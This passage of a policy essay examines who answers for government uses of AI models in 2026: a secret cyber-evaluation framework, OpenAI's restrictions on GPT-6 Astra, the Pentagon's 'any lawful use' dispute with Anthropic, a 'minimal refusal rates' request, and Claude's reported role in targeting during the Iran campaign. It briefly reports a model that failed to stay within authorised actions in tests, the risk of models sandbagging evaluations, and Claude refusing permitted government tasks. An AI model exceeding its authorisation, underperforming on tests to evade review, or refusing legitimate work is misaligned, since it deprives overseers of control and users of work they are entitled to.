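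None of these leaks shows who has the final say over trusted partners. Suppose a hospital network asks for early access to a new model to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and doesn't get it. The developer may have left it off the list by its own choice, an official may have struck it off, or the developer may have left it off because it guessed that an official would object. The hospital network would need to question the developer in the first case, the official in the second and both in the third. Without the text it can't tell which case it is in, and the developer and the official can each refer it to the other. A congressional committee could demand more answers, but several agencies share the review, so any official it summoned could say that a colleague elsewhere had made the assessment, as Kessler did over the Fable order.

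The administration has a reasonable argument for keeping some of this secret. If it published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, or to do badly to avoid review, and attackers might learn what the government worries about most. These risks are a reason to classify the tests and the threshold, as the order allows, but a weak reason to conceal which office makes a decision or whether a developer may overrule it. The White House official who defended the secrecy did not claim that the framework was classified, saying only that being unclassified did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it.

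Developers who have seen the text could explain more than they do, but outsiders couldn't check their account. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Such rules make it hard to hold anyone accountable, because officials can say that the company chose to follow them, while the company can use their secrecy to say that it had no choice. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill that would move oversight to a civilian agency, which would at least give Congress a specific office to contact. She argues that oversight there "can be seen and questioned".

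In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no report of its publication seems to have appeared by early December. The White House has been more open about a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal safety controls. After meeting the signatories on 3 December, it announced that they would hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether companies meet those dates, but the audits would not necessarily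 show whether an official had removed a customer from a list.

### OpenAI's own restrictions on Astra

In September OpenAI restricted a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, and presented the decision as its own. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the critical level of cyber risk and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

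Customers who think these restrictions are excessive can question OpenAI about them, as can critics who think it should not have released a critical-level model at all. The company has named the standard it applied and has to defend both the standard and the result.

The Astra release also gives some support to OpenAI's account of June. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below the critical level, but at first only about 20 companies could use it, even for ordinary office work. It planned to offer Astra, which it judged to be at that level, to paying ChatGPT users within days of the first release, with the most dangerous abilities held back. OpenAI's risk scale doesn't explain why it restricted the weaker model more tightly, but the government's request does. The comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had two more months to improve its safeguards before Astra.

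By September, however, the government's framework was also in place. If officials reviewed Astra under it, they may have helped choose the testers, and OpenAI would then be taking sole credit for a shared decision. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to attribute to OpenAI, since a developer doesn't need approval to withhold a model, though an official could have asked OpenAI to shelve it.

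## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Months before officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the Pentagon pressed developers to remove limits on how it could use their models. It dealt with them mainly as a customer, so each developer could bargain over the terms or decline to sign. OpenAI signed, but Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to national security.

### What the clause does

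AI developers usually require customers to accept a usage policy that lists prohibited uses of their models. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government may instead use the model for any purpose the law permits, and the supplier cannot impose stricter limits.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The instruction was in a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic the previous autumn, while the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform.

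The clause covers what the government may do with a model, but not necessarily what the model will do when asked. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and these can include lawful ones. A ministry that also wants the model to comply has to negotiate over how the developer builds it.

### Two exceptions and an ultimatum

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, for the news site The Intercept, that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The Pentagon had been using a special version of Claude since March, under a usage policy looser than the public one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned the mass surveillance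 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon does not seem to have thought these bans dangerous at the time, since it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February 2026. He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because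 he considered current models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

Amodei objected to Claude choosing targets because he feared it would do so badly, and to its use in surveillance because he feared it would do the job well. A manufacturer is normally the best judge of whether its product is fit for a purpose, but it has no special expertise in how much privacy citizens should have.

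Amodei and Hegseth had met two days earlier. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the account the court accepted as undisputed. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

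At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the formal justification, a four-page memorandum, on 2 March. Two days later, he sent Amodei revised contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

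### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post, and soon published extracts from it. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The ban on letting them independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The first version's surveillance terms mostly referred to existing laws. Critics objected that this added little, and Altman conceded that the company had rushed.

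A few days later OpenAI announced an amendment. The Pentagon agreed not to use the models intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

On paper, OpenAI obtained a limit on the practice Amodei had complained about. But the limit applies "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbade. If the limit does go further, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to one of the two exceptions it had just punished Anthropic for seeking.

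xAI and Google have reportedly accepted some form of the lawful-use standard too. When Biddle published the contract records in September, the government had not yet released documents on their classified work equivalent to OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic, before the designation | OpenAI, after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | Anthropic, in a usage policy that the Pentagon's suppliers accepted | The law and Pentagon policy, with a negotiated limit on domestic surveillance |
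| Who interprets them? | Disputed: Michael says the Pentagon would have had to ask Anthropic for exceptions | The Pentagon's lawyers, at least at first |
| Who can enforce them? | Anthropic, but only by complaining of a breach of contract | OpenAI, by its own account, through its safeguards, its staff and the right to end the contract |

Anthropic had stricter terms but hardly any means of enforcing them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use. The military version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist.

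OpenAI says it has more control, because it runs its models in the cloud, decides which safeguards to apply and has security-cleared staff involved. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called this "safety theater". He was an angry competitor writing on the day he lost the contract, but relying on such safeguards is a problem, because a model that matches names to travel records may have no way to tell whether the people are American, where the records came from or whether a judge approved the search. OpenAI's staff would know only if the Pentagon told them, though they are better placed to ask than Anthropic's staff were.

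### What "lawful" leaves to government lawyers

An agency might buy location data from phone apps and want a model to identify everyone who attended two protests. Under Anthropic's policy, the agency would have had to consider whether this was mass surveillance. Under a bare "any lawful use" clause, it would only have to ask its own lawyers whether the analysis is legal. They might well say yes, since the agency bought the data openly and no statute clearly forbids the analysis.

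Those lawyers don't approve everything automatically, and somebody in government has to interpret the law before a judge does. But in national security work their opinions are often secret, and the protesters may never learn that anyone tracked them. If they don't, nobody has both the knowledge and the standing to sue. A supplier that sees little of what its customer is doing may have a good claim for breach of contract if the use was illegal, but it has no way to find out.

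The law sets even fewer limits on autonomous weapons. No American statute bans them. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says that its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed. If that is right, weakening the directive later would not weaken the contract. But Pentagon lawyers would still be the first to decide what level of judgment was "appropriate" under the original directive.

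A developer that accepts the clause can truthfully say that it didn't decide whether a particular use was lawful, but it chose to rely on lawyers whose reasoning it would probably never see. Congress could ask such a developer what it knows, though Trump has made that more awkward. He has directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

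### Two courts on the designation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. It won in California and lost in Washington.

The California case concerned a 2010 procurement law that lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and struck down most of them on 27 August. She held that Hegseth had misapplied the law and that he and Trump had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. Much of her evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael had written that the risk from Anthropic grew when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but his emails during the negotiations had not mentioned any supply chain risk.

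The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had imposed similar limits for two years without alarming anyone, and the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the clause would not have reduced the risk. The lawyers had also backed away from their most frightening claim, that the company had a back door into models already in military use. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

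The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit was more deferential from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined in April to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

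The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Although the government had dropped its claim about tampering after delivery, the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

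Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", a phrase quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her view seems the better account of what happened, though not necessarily the better reading of the statute. Anthropic had listed in the contract what its product would not do, which a saboteur would have hidden, and a customer that dislikes such a list can buy something else.

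The Washington designation remains in force, so military contractors cannot use Anthropic's products in the work it covers. But it is much narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Justice Department conceded during the litigation that the Pentagon's contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. The ruling also does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

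On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

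According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael gave a broader account of the dispute on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is hard to square with Lin's finding that Anthropic had offered to give up everything but the two exceptions. Michael may have been describing older terms or defining autonomous warfare broadly.

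At least the Pentagon had to give its reasons to judges who could overturn its decision, which Lutnick never had to do over Fable. But neither court had to decide who would be accountable if the military misused Claude or Claude made a terrible mistake.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates" in an expanded version of the company's 2025 contract, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The Intercept obtained the document by suing for the military's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

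OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesperson says the document was an early draft, and that OpenAI rejected the language and the Pentagon removed it before the two signed. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number as the disputed document. The government's lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document with the clause was the signed one. The Intercept then contacted OpenAI, and a few hours after the confirmation, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard it.

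OpenAI's account may well be true, even though the reversal looks bad. An agency can easily release the wrong file, and a lawyer can easily confirm it without checking. The company or the Pentagon could largely prove the account by publishing the relevant page of the signed contract. The published records also don't show whether OpenAI built such a model anyway, which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove, or how anyone would have measured the rate.

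There are good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and few people would object. Similarly, an analyst translating a bomb-maker's notes needs a model that will read them. But "minimal" doesn't specify which refusals should be removed. They could include a refusal to discuss explosives and also a refusal to draw up a list of journalists to watch.

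If a developer builds such a model at the Pentagon's request, the Pentagon will choose how to use it, but the developer has still chosen to build it, and only the developer can settle most of the details, such as which refusals to train away and how to test what else has changed. A model trained to stop objecting to questions about explosives could also become less likely to warn an officer that there is a hospital on a target list. The Pentagon would not have asked for that change and might not notice it until too late, and the developer would be responsible for having failed to check for it.

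The appeals court in Washington that sided with the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a risk largely because the company decides, through training, what Claude will refuse to do. If a developer has enough control to be blamed when its model refuses too much, it also has enough to be blamed when the model refuses too little. The judges were interpreting a procurement law and did not draw this conclusion, but it is hard to see how a developer could accept the first claim and reject the second.

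If OpenAI struck out the "minimal refusal" clause and still got the contract, as it says in its defence, then a developer could refuse such a request without losing the customer. OpenAI could not later say that the Pentagon had left it no choice about a model's refusals, unless the Pentagon's position had since hardened. It may have, because Hegseth's memo was less than a month old when OpenAI signed the February paper, and Anthropic had not yet been punished.

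### Should a supplier have a veto?

The best reason for the Pentagon to resist private limits on its use of force is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. Amodei accepts much of this argument, and wrote in his statement that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Soldiers also need to know in advance that their equipment will work. If every maker of software, satellites and engines attached its own moral conditions, officers would have to plan around dozens of different sets of rules. Some might be far worse than Anthropic's, such as a rule forbidding customers to defend an ally that the company's owner disliked.

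As an example of what worried him, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of Anthropic's red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, an Anthropic employee might have had to decide, in the middle of an attack, whether soldiers could use a tool they already had. That would have amounted to a veto, even if Anthropic meant it as a concession. It would have been better either to allow no exceptions or to let a commander make one in an emergency and explain it afterwards.

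Yet the democratic argument doesn't justify most of what the Pentagon did. An elected government can have the final word on the use of force without being entitled to buy every tool on its own terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and OpenAI was ready to sign. The Pentagon could have stopped using Anthropic, as Lin said it was free to do. Instead, it tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with the company. Even the judges who upheld the designation relied on the ordinary worry that a product might not do what the customer needs. They did not hold that suppliers must agree to any use the law permits.

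It also matters which part of the elected government decided. Hegseth imposed the clause by memorandum. Congress has not voted to let the military use AI to analyze purchased records of Americans' lives, and Amodei pointed out that members of both parties oppose the purchases. The Pentagon could reply that Congress has not banned the practice either, and that a company has no business enforcing a law that legislators declined to pass. That is a fair reply to Anthropic's objection on surveillance, but it has little force against the objection to autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer that says its product is unsafe for some purpose is giving the buyer information it needs. The Pentagon could have tested that claim and had been offered help doing so.

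Suppliers know their product's weaknesses, profit from the sale, and are freest to refuse before they sign, so it is reasonable to hold them accountable for the customers and terms they choose. A developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause gives up its say over lawful uses as part of the sale. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors, and OpenAI proved him right within days, but as Thompson argues, the availability of other vendors does not excuse the one that signs.

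This principle is uncomfortable for both companies. OpenAI has a good defense if the Pentagon uses its models illegally, because the contract forbids that. Its defense is much weaker if the use is lawful but appalling, unless one of its few specific limits applies. Anthropic excluded two uses, so it has to answer for permitting the others, including offensive hacking and operational planning. It also has to explain why it relied for so long on promises it could not check. The answer may be that the Pentagon's promises are worth something even without inspectors, because officers and lawyers inside the department may insist on keeping them.

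Anthropic's refusal did expose it to large losses. It told the court that, if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars in 2026. But Lin blocked the broadest measures, and in November Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to CNBC figures cited in Freedom Bunker. A developer of that size can evidently survive turning down the Pentagon. A start-up that gets most of its income from military contracts might not, so it could more credibly say that it had little choice.

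## Who answered for military operations that used AI models

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American officers reportedly still had access to Claude through another company's targeting system. On the first day, American missiles destroyed a primary school. In March, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that operational decisions were not theirs to make. That is true of the choice of targets, but it does not obviously cover everything else the companies did. So far, nobody in the government has publicly answered for the destruction of the school.

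### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

US special forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company whose platforms the Pentagon uses widely. The report may well be right, but it remains an allegation by unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). It is also unclear how the forces used the model, as Straight Arrow News noted in *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Claude could have helped to plan the assault or only summarised a few files.

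Anthropic told Fox News that it "cannot comment" on whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation, according to WRGA News. It added that every user had to follow its usage policies and that it worked closely with partners to ensure they did. Yet after the raid, an Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether the forces had used Claude, Scientific American reported. A company that has to ask how its model was used is poorly placed to ensure that users follow its policies. The question alarmed the Pentagon, although Anthropic disputes that it was meant as disapproval.

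The evidence on Iran is better because named officials have confirmed that the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and helps officers find targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that a commander could now identify a target and choose how to attack it "all from one system". The day before, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds.

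Neither man named Claude in those remarks, and the Pentagon declined to say whether it was using the model in Iran. Three people told the Washington Post that Claude was part of Maven during the campaign, and two of them said the military would keep using it until a replacement arrived. The News International carried the Post's report as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). On 5 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, came close to confirming Claude's use in the campaign. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that his priority was to keep soldiers from losing "important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

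The sources disagree about what Claude did inside Maven. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets, giving their coordinates and ranking them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps people work with Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Much of Maven predates chatbots. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an even narrower role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

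These accounts are compatible if Maven as a whole produced the lists and Claude read some of the files behind them. Claude's role would then be smaller than the first headlines suggested, but it could still be harmful. An officer with forty more sites to check that morning might read a summary that describes a compound as a naval headquarters and never open the file, which shows that the last visit to the site was ten years ago.

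### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States carried out the strike, two officials told The Intercept for *Pentagon Report* (2026).

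The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show that by 2017 the Iranians had walled it off and given it separate entrances, and that a year later it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the database still listed the school as a military site.

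The fullest account of what happened next is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article that ran in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, who spoke anonymously. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time for checks. Using Maven, staff did in minutes much of the preparation that used to take hours. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it is unclear why.

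Other officials said AI played a smaller part. Some told the New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology", and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, since an internet search would have turned up the school. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), in The New Arab, relays a more damning account from CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets carried warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with staff waiting for Maven to warn them, unless the warnings were in a different system or reached different people. If CNN's sources are right, the people who ignored the warnings are far more responsible than anyone who wrote the software.

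Most likely, people put the school on the target list by mistake, and speed and too much trust in Maven then made anyone less likely to notice. No sound source connects Claude to the choice of the school. Soon after the strike, a Pentagon programmer told a local news outlet that the department had built "a Claude-based system" into many of its core decisions, but that is not evidence about how this target was chosen. heise online concluded in *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part.

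Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that people who use such tools often come to rely on them in ways the contract does not provide for. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some.

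So Palantir was able to build the check that officers had wrongly assumed they already had. Nobody has shown that the company knew of this assumption, so this doesn't prove it should have built the check earlier, but it was well placed to find out. Some of its employees are former senior officers with high-level clearances who keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. If any of them heard an officer say that Maven would catch stale intelligence, they should have corrected him, whatever the contract said about data.

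### What "operational decisions" leaves out

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in March that they do not make operational decisions. Amodei wrote on 5 March that no private company should be involved in such decisions, which he called "the role of the military". His two exceptions, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, concerned broad areas of use, not particular missions.

This division is sensible for choosing targets. Nobody at Anthropic chose to hit Minab or had the intelligence to judge whether a building was a barracks or a school, and it would be much more alarming if a company's engineers voted on air strikes. But the developer makes several other decisions that affect whether officers choose targets well.

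The developer decides, among other things, what to tell the customer about a model's errors. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued in a December 2025 paper that the government should ban generative AI from guiding any weapon, because language models are "inherently unreliable". The companies' leaders partly agree. Amodei had said that models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and Altman wrote in early March that there were "many things the technology just isn't ready for". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* carried all three remarks. An officer needs more specific information, such as how often the model omits an important detail when it summarises a long intelligence file. The developer is best able to measure that, and can do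 so without knowing any targets.

The companies also decide which dangers to warn about. Anthropic refused to let Claude run weapons with no human involved, but a human who approves targets faster than he can check them offers little more protection than no human at all. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's proposals automation bias, and Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worries that it could make approval of targets "a mere formality". Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, and Cooper says they do. A supplier that thinks its model is too unreliable to act alone should still say how much checking it considers enough. If it recommends ten minutes per summary, a commander planning a thousand strikes for the first day knows he needs more staff or fewer targets.

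Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely performed as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military was using these tools to generate as many potential targets as possible. The officials' account is a weaker defence of the suppliers than it sounds, because a tool that works as intended is still badly designed if it produces more than its users can safely review. The Pentagon asked for speed, but its suppliers knew more about what would go wrong at that speed.

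In the statement that left operations to the military, Amodei also promised to provide Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch to another model. He had a serious reason, since officers who suddenly lost a tool they used every day might make worse mistakes. Trump's order had also allowed the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. But nobody ordered Anthropic to offer its engineers' help. Its leaders decided to support the war five days after it began, and they have to defend that decision on its merits.

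Cummings assigned half the blame to Anthropic, for "driving the hype", and half to the Pentagon, for firing the people who would have advised it against stupid uses of the technology. The halves are not literal, but she is right that a company is responsible for its own sales claims. If a company's marketing persuaded officers that a model could be trusted with intelligence files, the company cannot blame the chain of command for their trust.

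### No visibility and no "kill switch"

In April Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company had no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it. Axios' *Anthropic* reported the filing. Anthropic was then fighting its designation as a supply chain risk, so it had reason to stress its lack of control. But the claim seems to be true, since the government ultimately did not dispute it.

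Anthropic made the argument to show that it could not sabotage the armed forces, but the same facts help it against a charge of complicity in a bad strike. If an officer did ask Claude about the site at Minab, Anthropic could not have seen the question, corrected the answer or stopped the officer from acting on it. Not knowing about one prompt on a closed network is about as good an excuse as a supplier can have.

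Anthropic knew before it delivered Claude that it would not be able to monitor the model's use, and it has to answer for agreeing to those terms. The Pentagon does have good reasons to insist on them. Foreign spies could get target lists through a supplier that can read them, and a supplier that can switch off software during an attack may get soldiers killed. These reasons justify denying Anthropic a kill switch, and probably live access too, but they do not justify withholding all information from it. The Pentagon could give a few of Anthropic's security-cleared staff regular figures on the model's mistakes, or tell them when an investigation finds that a model's output contributed to civilian deaths. Anthropic could have asked for that as a condition of supply, as OpenAI says it did when it kept cleared staff involved in its own deployment.

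Anthropic's inability to see how its model performs after delivery therefore reduces its responsibility for a particular strike but makes its work before delivery more important. A company that will never see the faults that appear in use has to test more thoroughly beforehand than one that can fix them later, and its tests should resemble the tasks the officers will perform. Anthropic still has this responsibility when the Pentagon can run its own tests, because both can be at fault for missing the same defect and the developer is more likely to know where to look.

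Anthropic also had more influence than "no kill switch" suggests. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) list ways a supplier can shape military decisions from outside the chain of command. It writes the usage rules, trains the model to refuse certain requests, releases new versions and can threaten to withdraw. Often only the supplier can explain why the model gave a certain answer. The paper is conceptual, and Wei and Shu worry about the state losing control to companies. But a supplier with these powers also cannot plausibly claim that it was uninvolved.

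Anthropic could also ask questions. It did so after the Maduro raid, and the Pentagon's alarmed reaction gave every supplier a reason not to ask in future. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic asked about Minab. It had good reason to, because within two weeks of the strike the press had reported that Claude was part of the targeting system and that an American missile had hit the school. The answer would have mattered to anyone deciding whether to keep sending engineers. If Anthropic asked and got no reply, saying so would have helped Congress.

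### Whether the government answered

When companies say that operations are the military's business, they direct the public to the military for an explanation, but the military has explained very little about the Minab strike. Central Command carried out the strike, commissioned the investigation and reviewed the findings. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to hold it back until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It appears that the report had still not been released by early December.

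Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", and in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. By then the military had known otherwise for months. The Pentagon was quicker after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, accepting responsibility and publishing details within a month. Some delay over Minab is reasonable, because investigators had no access to the site and had to interview many people during a war, but this does not explain why the government could not acknowledge firing the missiles.

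The published accounts mention no compensation for the families. Offering it would be awkward while the president denies that the strike was American, and US law gives the families little prospect of suing the government over a combat decision. The relatives of six American soldiers killed by an Iranian drone in Kuwait on 1 March have fared somewhat better. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that in mid-November the Army briefed at least three of those families on its findings, in one case for about three hours, though it had not published the report. The relatives could question a general but had no power to act on his answers, and several were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability.

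In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in the town of Lamerd. They said the failure to verify the target at Minab "went beyond negligence". Their report is not binding, as the Hindustan Times noted in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, though it could help a later case in an international court. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

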